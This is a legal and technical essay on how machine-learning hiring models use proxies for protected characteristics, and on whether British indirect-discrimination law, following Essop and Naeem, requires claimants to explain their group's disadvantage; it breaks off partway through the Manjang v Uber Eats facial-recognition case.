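# Proxy Variables in Machine-Learning Models and Indirect Discrimination Without an Explanation of the Disadvantage

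## Proxy variables and the two kinds of discrimination

Anti-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, which lawyers call protected characteristics. A machine-learning model can put people who share a protected characteristic at a disadvantage even if it has no record of that characteristic. Suppose an employer trains a model to rank job applicants and leaves their sex out of the data. The model still ranks women lower on average, because career gaps and certain hobbies and phrases lower an applicant's score, and these are all more common in women's applications. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 260 men and 140 women get an interview.

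Amazon drew criticism in 2018 for a résumé-screening tool that reportedly worked much like this. According to *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021), the tool did not receive applicants' sex. It had learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, and it could tell the sexes apart by words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often. Models can also disadvantage men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited thirteen language models and found that ten favoured female candidates, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and that only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, significantly favoured men.

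### How a model acquires proxies

The people who build a model first choose a target variable, the outcome they want it to predict, such as a callback, a performance rating, or the repayment of a loan. They collect past cases with recorded outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The procedure can use any input that improves the match, regardless of why that input correlates with the outcome.

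A protected characteristic such as sex can influence a model's predictions in two ways. If the target variable is whether past recruiters called an applicant back, and those recruiters preferred men, then sex itself predicts the outcome, and any input that reveals sex will improve the model's predictions. If the target variable is something like repayment, an input may carry real information about both the outcome and a protected characteristic. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but can also indicate the person's age. A proxy variable is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected characteristic. Whether the legal definition should require anything more is disputed.

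The first remedy most people think of is to delete the column that records sex. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as generally insufficient because other inputs still carry the information. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), call this "redundant encodings", meaning that other data in the set already reveal who belongs to a protected group.

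Parasurama and Sedoc measured how redundantly résumés can encode an applicant's sex. They took 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American technology firms and paired men with women of similar experience, education and skills, so that occupation alone would not reveal sex. They then trained classifiers to predict each applicant's sex and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 on the full text, 0.78 without names, email addresses and links, and 0.75 without words such as "waitress" either. Removing hobbies as well left the score at 0.75. A more capable language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

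When Parasurama and Sedoc went on to delete the 5,000 most telling terms, the score was still 0.76. It fell to 0.54 only after they had deleted 40,000. Even these later figures may overstate how well deletion works, because they did not retrain the classifier on the shortened résumés, which might have let it use the signals that remained.

Some of the remaining proxies are very hard to foresee. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names and changing nothing else. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A classifier could still tell résumés written for male names from those written for female names, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's résumés and 0.92 for Gemini's. Much of the signal came from the word *Fachkraft*, a formally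 neutral term for a skilled worker, which the models tended to use for women while using near-synonyms for men. Whether a name was German or Turkish, by contrast, left almost no trace, so redundancy varies from one characteristic to another. Leininger and colleagues add that such leakage is a precondition of biased screening and does not prove that any employer discriminates.

Weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose that five details each appear twice as often in women's applications as in men's, and that within each sex they occur independently of one another. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, an applicant with one of these details has a two-thirds probability of being a woman. For an applicant with all five, the probability is 97 per cent. Someone who checked the inputs one at a time might pass them all. Removing a single obvious proxy therefore achieves little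 where sex itself helps to predict the target, because, as Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the model comes to rely on less intuitive proxies.

Deleting everything that correlates with sex also removes some information relevant to the job. Parasurama and Sedoc could reduce the AUC for predicting sex to about 0.7 before their screening model got worse at its own task, predicting callbacks. Part of the accuracy lost beyond that point may have been accuracy in copying recruiters' preferences. In a test on Adult, a standard set of American census records, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) corrected every decision that its method flagged as biased. The rate of favourable outcomes for the worse-off sex rose from 8 to 45 per cent of the other sex's rate, but no further. The remaining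 gap came from education and hours worked, which the method treats as merit.

Removing the protected attribute can even make matters worse. In a worked hiring example, the Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss* removed the gender column and retrained the model on experience alone. Accuracy fell from 77 to 74 per cent, and the share of women among those selected shrank. This can happen when women perform better than men with the same recorded years of experience, perhaps because career breaks reduce recorded experience more than they reduce skill. A model can allow for that difference only if it has data on sex.

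### The stages of a claim

Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, observed that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with a protected characteristic before it becomes worrying. British and European law starts from how an employer treats people and how its rules affect them, rather than from a correlation threshold, and it distinguishes two wrongs.

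Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". Indirect discrimination is applying to everyone a rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and that its user cannot justify. European Union law makes the same distinction. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police force that rejects everyone under 1.70 metres. The rule excludes most women without mentioning sex, and the EU's Court of Justice treated a height rule of this kind as indirect discrimination. The distinction matters because a defendant can rarely justify direct discrimination (age is the main exception in Britain), while the defence to an indirect claim is much wider. If a model has no data on sex, any sex discrimination it produces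 will normally be indirect, though using a proxy that matches a protected characteristic closely enough can count as direct discrimination.

An indirect claim in Britain has four stages, which the opening example can illustrate.

1. The claimant identifies a provision, criterion or practice (PCP), the statute's broad term for a rule or way of doing things, which the employer applies or would apply to men and women alike. Here it is the practice of interviewing only the applicants whom the model ranks in the top fifth.
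2. She shows that the practice puts women at a particular disadvantage compared with men. The interview rates, 14 per cent against 26, are evidence of that. Statistics are the usual evidence, but not the only possible kind.
3. She shows that the practice put her at that disadvantage too. The employer can answer that it did not, for instance because she missed the deadline and the model never scored her.
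4. The employer shows justification: that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant must prove the first three stages, and the employer must prove the fourth. Under section 136 of the Equality Act, if there are facts from which a court could decide, in the absence of any other explanation, that the employer broke the law, the court must find against the employer unless the employer shows that it did not. A claimant who establishes such facts has a prima facie case. EU law shifts the burden of proof in a similar way. Since January 2024, the British Act has also protected people outside the group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage, so a father with a long career gap might claim alongside the women.

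A prima facie case does not by itself establish liability. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court stressed that nobody has discriminated unlawfully until the claim has passed all four stages, and that there is no shame in having to justify a rule. For example, if a fire service can justify a fitness test that more women than men fail, the test is lawful and the difference in pass rates may continue.

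The nearest American terms are disparate treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, statistics can establish a prima facie case of disparate impact. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the four-fifths rule, a benchmark in federal guidelines that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's as evidence of disparate impact. In the example, the women's rate is 54 per cent of the men's. Once a worker establishes a prima facie case, the employer must show business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

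The American and European concepts differ most for direct discrimination. Disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, as Weerts and colleagues point out, whereas direct discrimination in EU law requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases. Usage also varies by field. Sharma writes that people in lending generally define disparate treatment to include decisions that rely on proxies, which a British lawyer would mostly classify as indirect discrimination. Disparate impact is also under political pressure in the United States. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts.

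### Three questions about explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of the 260 men and 140 women may be asking any of three questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An explanation of the disadvantage to women as a group might be that they more often leave paid work to look after children, so a rule against career gaps excludes more of them. In British cases, a fact that combines with the rule to produce the disadvantage is called a context factor. Several context factors may operate at once, and their effects may oppose each other. *PopResume* (2026) separates gaps between groups that arise through applicants' qualifications from those that arise through signals such as names and addresses, and reports cases in which opposing effects cancel out. Equal interview rates for men and women would therefore not show that a model does not use sex.

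A career gap might predict poor ratings because skills fade during a long absence. It might instead predict them because managers gave poor ratings to women, and a gap tends to reveal that the worker is a woman. Knowing why women have more gaps does not help to choose between these explanations, and an employer could prove that skills fade without learning why women are absent more. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich built their fictional case of a police hiring model on this uncertainty about why a model's inputs predict its target variable.

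Software can often help explain why an employer refused a particular applicant. Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP values, which estimate how much a prediction changes when one masks a particular word or input. Applied to the hiring model, SHAP values might show that one woman did not get an interview because of a two-year gap. They would not show why gaps predict performance, or why women have more of them. Likewise, in the German résumés, the researchers could name the word that identified the women, but that word does not explain why the language models used it for women.

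The legal problem arises when the first two questions have no answer and the third does, or it is at least clear that the ranking kept the claimant out. Can the disadvantage alone then make the use of the model indirect discrimination, if the employer fails to justify it? For an ordinary written test, the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant need not explain why her group does worse. An employer may be able to show that the model's rankings match later job performance without being able to explain why. It is much harder to settle whether such evidence is enough for justification or business necessity when the model may predict performance only because it uses a substitute for sex.

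## The Home Office promotion test and the prison chaplains' pay scale

The written test in *Essop* was the Core Skills Assessment, which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used from 2007 to 2013. Staff who wanted promotion to certain management grades had to pass it before taking a second test designed for the particular post. The assessment was the same for every job at a given grade. Mr Essop, an immigration officer who had worked for the Home Office since 1995, failed it, as did the other 48 claimants in his group.

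The Home Office had paid for the evidence the claimants relied on. In 2010 Pearn Kandola, a firm of occupational psychologists, reported to it that black and minority ethnic candidates passed less often than white candidates, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed less often than younger ones. According to the UK Supreme Court, the minority pass rate was 40.3 per cent of the white rate, and the older candidates' rate was 37.4 per cent of the younger candidates'. If 60 per cent of white candidates had passed, for example, about 24 per cent of minority candidates would have.

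In *Home Office (UK Border Agency) v Essop & Ors* (Employment Cases Update, 2015), the Court of Appeal took the two ratios from a 2011 follow-up report by another firm, Tyzack Associates. Tyzack put the risk that either gap had arisen by chance at 0.1 per cent. (Strictly, such a figure is how often a gap that large would occur if the two groups were equally likely to pass.) The age analysis compared 698 younger candidates with 628 older ones. For race, Pearn Kandola had pooled all non-white candidates to get a bigger sample, and the Home Office objected that such a pool is not a racial group. The Supreme Court did not have to decide that point. Neither firm could explain why the gaps existed.

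### From the tribunal to the settlement

Before the full hearing, the parties wanted to settle whether the claimants had to prove the reason for the lower pass rates. In 2013 Employment Judge Baron held that they did, and that each claimant also had to prove why he or she had failed. He reasoned that, because many minority and older candidates passed, the group's disadvantage could only be a higher likelihood of failing, and that failing did not by itself show that whatever raised this likelihood had affected a particular claimant. He gave the hypothetical example of a test that requires good spoken English. A minority candidate who spoke it excellently but failed for some other reason would be benefiting from "a statistical fluke" if he could rely on his group's figures.

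Mr Justice Langstaff reversed this in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr S Essop & Others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2014). The wording of section 19 of the Equality Act, which defines indirect discrimination, does not require a claimant to show why the disadvantage arises, and he thought that was enough to decide the case. As a matter of policy, he also reasoned that if neither side can say which feature of a test causes the disadvantage, requiring an explanation would demand the impossible and leave the employer free to keep using the test without legal constraint. Counsel for the claimants had pointed to an example in the official code of practice on the Act, in which a man who complains about a psychometric test on which men score lower than women can rely on the scores without having to explain them.

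The Court of Appeal then restored the requirement to show why a rule disadvantages a group. Sir Colin Rimer thought it "conceptually impossible" to prove the disadvantage without doing so. His examples were cases where the reason is well known. For instance, a woman who objects to a rule requiring full-time work points to childcare, and she must show that childcare is a difficulty for her too. Counsel for the Home Office had argued that her claim would fail if she only wanted to play golf on Friday afternoons.

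Sir Colin recognised that the claimants would probably never be able to prove the reason, and that apparently unlawful discrimination might continue as a result, which he considered contrary to the public interest. He therefore allowed them to rely on section 136, the rule on the burden of proof. They could argue that the statistics were enough for a tribunal to infer, in the absence of another explanation, that each of them had suffered the same disadvantage as the group. The Home Office would then have to disprove it. He even accepted that the claimants could answer the "why" question by saying that their groups were more likely to fail. That answer only restates the gap, and if it was enough, it is hard to see what remained of the requirement to prove a reason.

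In April 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claimants' appeal and sent the claims back to the employment tribunal. Accounts of what happened there come mainly from the claimants' own lawyers. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Essop & Others v Home Office landmark indirect race and age discrimination* (2019), the Home Office continued to defend the test. Thompsons Solicitors recall its argument that the procedure was fair, systematic and transparent and maintained public confidence in the service. On the last working day before the hearing, the Home Office disclosed an internal report from 2013, in which an equality expert found that it had never done a study to check its belief that the test picked the best candidates. The hearing began on 18 February 2019, and Eastern Eye's *Home Office pays 1 million in compensation to civil servants* dates the settlement to 27 February.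 The Home Office agreed to pay £1,078,000 without admitting liability, and the reason for the gap was still unknown.

No tribunal therefore decided whether the Home Office could justify the test against these claimants, but one had already decided that question in Graham Dean's case. Prospect's *Seven-year legal battle brings discrimination victory for dozens of civil servants* reports that Dean, a technical specialist at the Home Office, had failed the assessment four times, although his managers had commended him for promotion. In 2012 an employment tribunal rejected the argument that he had to prove why he failed. It found indirect discrimination by race and age, and held that the Home Office could not justify the test because the competencies tested did not match those the job required. One tribunal's ruling does not bind another, but *Dean* ended in a finding of liability for an unexplained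 disadvantage, whereas *Essop* established only that such a finding was possible.

### What every definition has in common

Lady Hale, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's only judgment in the appeals, reviewed the definitions of indirect discrimination that Parliament and the European Union had adopted since 1975. The wording had changed several times, but she found six features relevant to the appeals that all the versions shared.

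1. None of the definitions expressly requires an explanation of why a rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Often the reason is obvious, as with women and a minimum height. But there is no generally accepted explanation of why women have on average achieved lower grades at chess than men, and an employer who insisted on a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.
2. Direct discrimination needs a causal link between the treatment and the protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination needs one between the rule and the disadvantage. It takes for granted that the employer treats everyone alike, and it aims at equality of results unless the employer can justify the rule.
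3. Context factors, a term she took from counsel for Mr Naeem, the claimant in the other appeal, are very varied. They may be genetic, such as height, or social, such as the expectation that women will do most of the caring at home. They may be old habits of employment, such as starting everyone at the bottom of a pay scale. A second rule can also be a context factor. In *Homer*, an earlier case, a police employee of 62 could not get the law degree he needed for promotion before the normal retirement age of 65. A context factor need not be unlawful, nor within the employer's control.
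4. The rule need not hurt every member of the group. If every minority candidate had failed, Lady Hale remarked, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination, with the test as a proxy for race, much as pension age stood in for sex in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*.
5. Claimants commonly prove the disadvantage with statistics.
6. The employer can always try to justify the rule. Lady Hale detected some reluctance in the earlier cases to reach this stage and thought it misplaced. A wise employer, she added, monitors the effects of its practices and looks for changes that would remove a disparity while still achieving the result it wants.

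These features support the claimants, but they do not fully answer the Home Office's case. Its lawyers could accept that the definition does not expressly require a reason for the disadvantage and still argue that the words "that disadvantage" imply that requirement. A claimant must show that the rule put her at the same disadvantage as her group, and the lawyers could say that no one can tell whether it is the same without knowing its cause.

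Lady Hale replied that the claimant's disadvantage must correspond to the group's, and that whether it does depends on how one describes them. If the disadvantage is failing the test, everyone who failed has suffered it. If it is being more likely to fail, every minority candidate has suffered it, including those who passed. She preferred the first description, though neither includes a reason for the disadvantage. Women as a group, for example, are more likely to fall short of a height requirement, and a particular woman does fall short of it. The disadvantage is the same, but it is potential for the group and actual for her.

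### Riding on other people's claims

The Home Office also worried that undeserving claimants might benefit from the claims of deserving ones. The Court of Appeal discussed the example of a candidate who arrives very late, does not finish, and fails. Lady Hale accepted that this candidate should lose his claim. The employer may show that he failed because of his own conduct, in which case the test did him no harm. He is also in a materially different position from someone who prepared and arrived on time, and section 23 of the Act requires a comparison of people whose circumstances do not materially differ. The employer may also be able to justify the test.

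Mr Justice Langstaff had been willing to let a claimant win even if he had failed the test for a reason of his own, and then to reduce his compensation, perhaps to nothing. Sir Colin Rimer could not see why such a claimant should win at all, and the Supreme Court's answer is closer to Sir Colin's. But the Supreme Court requires the Home Office to show that the particular claimant failed for a reason of his own, whereas the Court of Appeal's approach required the claimants to show that they had not.

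A harder case than lateness is the candidate who prepared properly, arrived on time, and would have failed a fair test too. At the invented white pass rate of 60 per cent, about 24 of every 100 minority candidates would pass and 76 would fail. If a fair test would have passed them at the white rate, 40 would still have failed, so 36 of the 76 failures are surplus, but nobody can say which 36. It would be arbitrary to require each claimant to show that she would probably have passed a fair test. Based on these figures, her chance would be 47 per cent, and all 76 claimants would lose. With a white pass rate of 70 per cent and the same ratio between minority and white pass rates, each claimant's chance would be 58 per cent, and all would win.

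Lady Hale's approach avoids the calculation because it treats the claimant's disadvantage as failing the test and therefore being ineligible for promotion. The claimant's chance of passing some other test can still affect compensation. Langstaff thought that it could greatly reduce an award for future loss, and that in some cases a tribunal might only declare that the employer had broken the law.

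*The Reason Why*, an article written after the Court of Appeal's ruling but before the Supreme Court's, goes further and argues that the coat-tailer is a false problem. A successful claim should lead to a fair test, in which a weak candidate will fail again, "this time for the right reasons". The article applies the same reasoning to Judge Baron's fluent English speaker. If a good speaker fails an exam that is supposed to test spoken English, the exam is flawed. If the exam is supposed to test something else, only the employer can explain what that is and whether the job requires it, and it does so at the justification stage.

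The argument is persuasive about what should happen to the test but less helpful about money, since a tribunal cannot order an employer to adopt a new test. A tribunal can declare the claimant's rights, make a recommendation or award compensation, and the 49 claimants received compensation.

The golfer differs from all of these because the reason for the group's disadvantage is known. Langstaff made this point in response to the Home Office's earlier version of the example, a woman who wanted part-time work to pursue a hobby. An employer has some basis for distinguishing one woman from another only if it knows why a full-time rule disadvantages women, which in this case is childcare. An explanation can therefore help the employer, because it may let the employer show that the group's difficulty did not affect a particular claimant. An employer that cannot explain the gap has to rely on other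 things, such as lateness.

### Correlation and the cause that remains

Claimants still have to prove causation. Lady Hale said the essential element of the claim is "a causal connection" between the rule and the disadvantage suffered by both the group and the individual. She approved of statistical evidence but wrote in the same paragraph that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link". The claimants' table of pass rates still helped their case, although it showed only a correlation.

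The case involves three causal claims, and the statistics have to prove only part of what is claimed. The judgment can still be read as lowering the standard. Lowenthal (2017), in *Essop v Home Office*, a comment published the day after the ruling, took it to mean that claimants may prove the connection "from evidence of mere correlation". That describes the evidence well enough, but it makes the inference from that evidence look more doubtful than it was.

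The Home Office's own rule made anyone who failed the test ineligible for promotion, so no statistics are needed to show that failing had this effect. The same is true of any pass mark, including a cut-off on a model's score. The pass rates and the significance test can support the further claim that the test excluded minority candidates at a higher rate than white ones, and that this was not an accident of who happened to sit it. The claimants did not have to prove why minority candidates failed more often. The context factor might have been something about their schooling, the style of the questions or the markers, but the correlation between race and failure is poor evidence for any particular explanation.

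The claimants did have to prove that the rule caused the disadvantage, and Lady Hale's test was whether the disadvantage would have occurred but for the rule. Both the rule and the context factor are causes by this test, since removing either would end the disadvantage. One can be confident that without the Core Skills Assessment nobody would have missed promotion for failing it, even without knowing what the context factor was.

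Even a highly significant gap in pass rates can mislead. Suppose that most minority candidates worked in one office, where the computers kept crashing during the test, and that candidates of all races in that office did equally badly. The Home Office would say that the crashes caused the failures and that the circumstances of the two groups were materially different. The claimants would say that the crashes were a context factor which, together with the pass requirement, kept them from promotion. Section 23 supports the employer's argument and Lady Hale's third feature supports the claimants', and *Essop* gives no formula for choosing between them. Langstaff had left it to tribunals to decide which differences are material, but warned them not to define the groups so narrowly that they lose sight of the intended comparison.

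### The chaplains' pay scale

The outcome of *Naeem*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same judgment, depended on the same kind of disagreement. Mr Naeem is an imam who became a chaplain at Bullingdon prison in June 2001, at first for an hourly fee. Until 2002 the Prison Service gave salaried posts to Christian chaplains but not to Muslim ones, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaried Muslim chaplains. Mr Naeem got a salaried post in October 2004. Chaplains normally started at the bottom of a pay scale and moved up it each year, and at that time reaching the top took 17 years.

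On 1 April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 in average basic pay and Christian chaplains £33,811, a difference of £1,964, or just under 6 per cent. Everybody agreed that the gap arose because no Muslim could have been on the scale before 2002, whereas many Christians had been, and so on average had climbed further. A Christian and a Muslim who started on the same day and had the same appraisals would have earned the same. Mr Naeem claimed that the scale discriminated indirectly by religion and race, because it paid him less in a job where length of service was a poor indicator of ability. Law & Religion UK's *Prison chaplains, pay progression and discrimination* (2015) records that he did not allege direct discrimination.

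In *Naeem v The Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Lord Justice Underhill held that the "only material cause" of the pay gap was that Muslim chaplains had on average started more recently. That reflected no characteristic "peculiar to them as Muslims", only the fact that the Prison Service had not needed them earlier. He contrasted the chaplains with women, who in his view are inherently liable to lose out under a length-of-service rule because they take career breaks to look after children. He also thought employers should not have to justify a pay practice without "in truth an element of discrimination", because justification is not always easy and the inquiry can expose all sorts of unfairness that have nothing to do with equality law.

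Lady Hale answered that almost any context factor would fail this test. Caring for a family is not peculiar to womanhood, since some women do most of it and some do not, yet courts already accepted that length-of-service rules can disadvantage women because of family care. If anything, the lack of demand for Muslim chaplains was more closely connected to their religion than many causes of women's disadvantage are to their sex. Accepting the claim at this stage means only that the employer may have to justify the rule.

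The ruling on Underhill's argument also supports the ruling in *Essop*. If a context factor had to be peculiar to the protected characteristic, claimants would have to identify it to show that it qualified, so they could never rely on an unexplained disadvantage.

The Prison Service's second defence concerned the pool, the set of people among whom a tribunal compares the two groups. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had counted only chaplains in post since 2002. It observed, in Employment Cases Update's *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), that the Prison Service had treated Mr Naeem exactly as it treated chaplains of any religion who started when he did. That pool shows no religious disadvantage because it excludes the context factor, the head start that only Christians could have had.

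The Supreme Court held that the pool should generally consist of everyone the rule affects, whether it helps or harms them. The pay scale affected all the chaplains the Prison Service employed, so the pool included all of them, and the scale put the Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage. Identifying the rule will therefore usually identify the pool, which leaves an employer less room to hide a disparity by choosing whom to count.

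Mr Naeem still lost. The employment tribunal that first heard his case had found the pay scale justified. He did not dispute that the scale's aim, to reward service and experience during an orderly move to a shorter scale, was legitimate, but he disputed that it was proportionate. The tribunal had found that a new chaplain needed at most six years to reach the standard that deserved top pay. The Prison Service had been reducing the time it took to reach the top of the scale, to nine years for someone who joined in 2009, until a government pay freeze interrupted the reductions. The Employment Appeal Tribunal thought that the tribunal had overlooked obvious alternatives, such as backdating Mr Naeem's length of service, starting him one step higher, or holding back rises at the top of the scale while improving pay lower down.

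Lady Hale agreed that where an employer is phasing out a disadvantage, the tribunal must ask whether it could do so faster, and must consider any alternatives that the claimant suggests or that are obvious. But whether such alternatives existed was a question of fact, and an appeal court may correct only errors of law. The tribunal had applied the right legal test, which was whether the disadvantage was no more than necessary. If the parties had not fully explored the alternatives at the first hearing, it was too late to do so on appeal. Mr Naeem therefore received nothing, although he could fully explain his disadvantage. The *Essop* claimants had shared more than a million pounds without having to explain theirs, which they could not do.

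### Is it fair to hold an employer liable for an effect?

The Home Office treated all its candidates alike and, as far as anyone could show, meant no harm. It could still have to answer for the result because, in Lady Hale's view, the law aims to level the playing field by dealing with "hidden barriers which are not easy to anticipate or to spot". If claimants had to explain a barrier before they could challenge it, the best-hidden barriers would be the hardest to challenge.

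*The Reason Why* makes a fuller case, starting from the premise that merit is equally spread among white and minority populations. Success rates should then be broadly similar, and a large gap that is not due to chance implies that the test is unfair. The article's main criticism of the Court of Appeal is that the court misplaced the burden of proof. A claimant who must prove the reason for the disadvantage may never reach the stage at which a tribunal can consider whether a less harmful test would work. If she must also prove that the reason is peculiar to her race or religion, her claim is close to one of direct discrimination, which leaves little for the law of indirect discrimination to cover.

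The argument does not need the premise of equal merit, which is false for some abilities. The article's example is *Meiorin*, a Canadian case about a fitness test for firefighters, which 65 to 70 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women passed at the first attempt. Women do have lower aerobic capacity on average. The Canadian Supreme Court still found a prima facie case, without asking the dismissed firefighter to prove that nothing else had caused her to fail, and then considered whether the job required that standard. On this approach, a gap in pass rates only has to be a good reason to examine the test. If minority candidates at the Home Office had had less chance to acquire skills that the higher grades needed, the Home Office might have been able to justify a test of those skills despite the gap.

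Philosophers have found it hard to say what makes indirect discrimination wrong. *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?* (Cossette-Lefebvre, 2025) starts from relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is roughly a matter of whether a society treats and regards all its members as equals. This view easily explains why it is wrong to turn someone away for being black, but it has trouble with a rule that treats everyone alike and only affects them differently. Relational egalitarians have offered three responses: the compounding argument, the negligence argument, and the argument that there is no such thing as indirect discrimination. Cossette-Lefebvre finds none of them fully convincing, and proposes instead that unequal results are wrongful when a practice either contributes to a group's structural disadvantage in society by tracking a "basing trait", presumably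 the trait that sets the group apart, or amounts to wrongful negligence.

On this account there is a good case against the Home Office. Its diversity data had shown the gaps since 2008, according to Garden Court Chambers, and by 2013 it had not checked whether the test picked better managers. That looks like negligence, whatever caused the gaps. The negligence matters particularly to the age claims, because it is doubtful that people over 35 are a structurally disadvantaged group. The case against the Prison Service is weaker, because it knew what its pay scale did and was shortening it until the pay freeze.

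British law requires neither structural disadvantage nor negligence. The psychometric test in the code of practice disadvantages men, and a careful employer that fails to justify its rule is as liable as a careless one. The law therefore covers more cases than Cossette-Lefebvre's two grounds do. This need not be a mistake, because the legal consequences can be milder than blame. If an employer did not intend to discriminate, a tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation. Underhill's worry partly remains, since defending a practice costs money even when the defence succeeds. But it is a worry about expense and inconvenience, and the employer usually has the best access to the evidence.

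A more practical doubt is how an employer can repair a test without knowing what is wrong with it. Langstaff compared the problem to smoking. Legislators may restrict tobacco because it causes lung cancer, without knowing which part of the smoke does the harm, but anyone who wants to make a safer cigarette will have to find out. Similarly, a tribunal can hold an employer liable without an explanation of the disadvantage, but an employer that wants to keep its test and remove the disparity may well need one. The Home Office never found an explanation and stopped using the test in 2013.

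## A recruitment score examined under British law

The Home Office candidates in *Essop* knew they had failed a test, but a job applicant screened by a model may know only that she did not get an interview. Under *Essop*, claimants do not have to explain why their group does worse. A hypothetical example shows how far that rule would help such an applicant.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an insurance company for trainee posts. The insurer uses a model bought from a vendor to score each applicant's predicted job performance, and it shortlists the 640 applicants with the highest scores. This time the lowest successful score is 61 out of 100, and the shortlist contains 400 men and 240 women. The model uses 60 inputs, none of which records sex, and neither the insurer nor the vendor can say why women score lower. When the vendor retrains the model 60 times, leaving out a different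 input each time, the number of women in the top 640 stays between 234 and 247. It is 246 when career gaps are left out.

The selection rates are 40 per cent for men and 24 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.6. A two-proportion test compares the difference of 0.16 with the variation expected if the score were unrelated to sex. The overall selection rate is 640 out of 2,000, or 0.32, so the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.021. Dividing 0.16 by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 7.7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion trials.

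### Which practice should she challenge?

A woman with a two-year career gap scored 57, was rejected, and wants to claim indirect discrimination. She has to choose a PCP to challenge, and her choice largely determines whether she will need to examine how the model works.

Challenging the practice of marking applicants down for career gaps would be a poor choice for her, although it is the obvious complaint for someone with a gap. To prove that the model marks gaps down, she would have to examine it, or at least run altered applications through it. Even if she proved this, the insurer would reply that without this input the shortlist would have had 246 women and 394 men, so career gaps can hardly be the problem. It could say much the same about each of the other 59 inputs, although together they produce the whole disparity. The "but for" test of causation has a known weakness when one cause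 can substitute for another. If two people each put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink, neither passes the test as a cause of the death, because the other's dose would have killed the victim anyway.

Challenging the score itself is easier, but a low score harms nobody until the insurer acts on it. If recruiters had read every application and treated the score as one factor among several, the claimant would have to show how far they followed it.

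The best choice of provision, criterion or practice (PCP) is the cut-off, which requires an applicant to be among the 640 highest scorers to get an interview. It closely resembles the PCP in *Essop*, the requirement to pass the Core Skills Assessment. The claimant needs the numbers of men and women above and below the cut-off, and her own result. How the model arrives at a score does not matter at this stage, because a score of 57 leads to rejection under the insurer's own rule.

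She could also challenge the whole procedure, from the application form to the shortlist. That makes sense if the insurer has mixed scores and human judgment so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. But the figures would then include applicants it rejected for other reasons, such as having no right to work in Britain, which could hide or exaggerate the model's effect. Tribunals do not insist on a formal rule. Foot Anstey's *Employment tribunal and court judgments* (2026) describes an appeal that upheld a finding of indirect race discrimination against Great Ormond Street Hospital, which had left a group of transferred staff on worse terms than its other staff for over a year.

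### Manjang v Uber Eats

In a real British claim about facial recognition, the claimant struggled to find out which practice had excluded him. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier of African descent, started delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. Uber later began asking him for selfies through the app, which Microsoft software or human reviewers compared with his profile photograph. On 30 April 2021 Uber told him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Later that evening it told him that he had failed a facial recognition check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a person to look at his photographs. Uber kept the suspension in place, citing "continued mismatches".

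He claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) lists the five PCPs in his original claim:

- having to go through the identity check to use the app;
- having to undergo facial recognition;
- deactivation or dismissal;
- deactivation without a human review of the photographs;
- communication by message, with no telephone call before deactivation.

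The disadvantage he alleged was that black couriers were less likely to pass the check and so more likely to lose their work.

Uber said he had the facts wrong. By its records, he had completed 43 checks, choosing the computer for 36 and passing all 36. He had failed one of the seven human checks, in December 2020, because of a dark photograph that Uber later thought probably did show him. Uber said it had suspended him because of login attempts in late April 2021 whose times and places suggested that more than one person was using the account. It asked the tribunal to strike out the claim.

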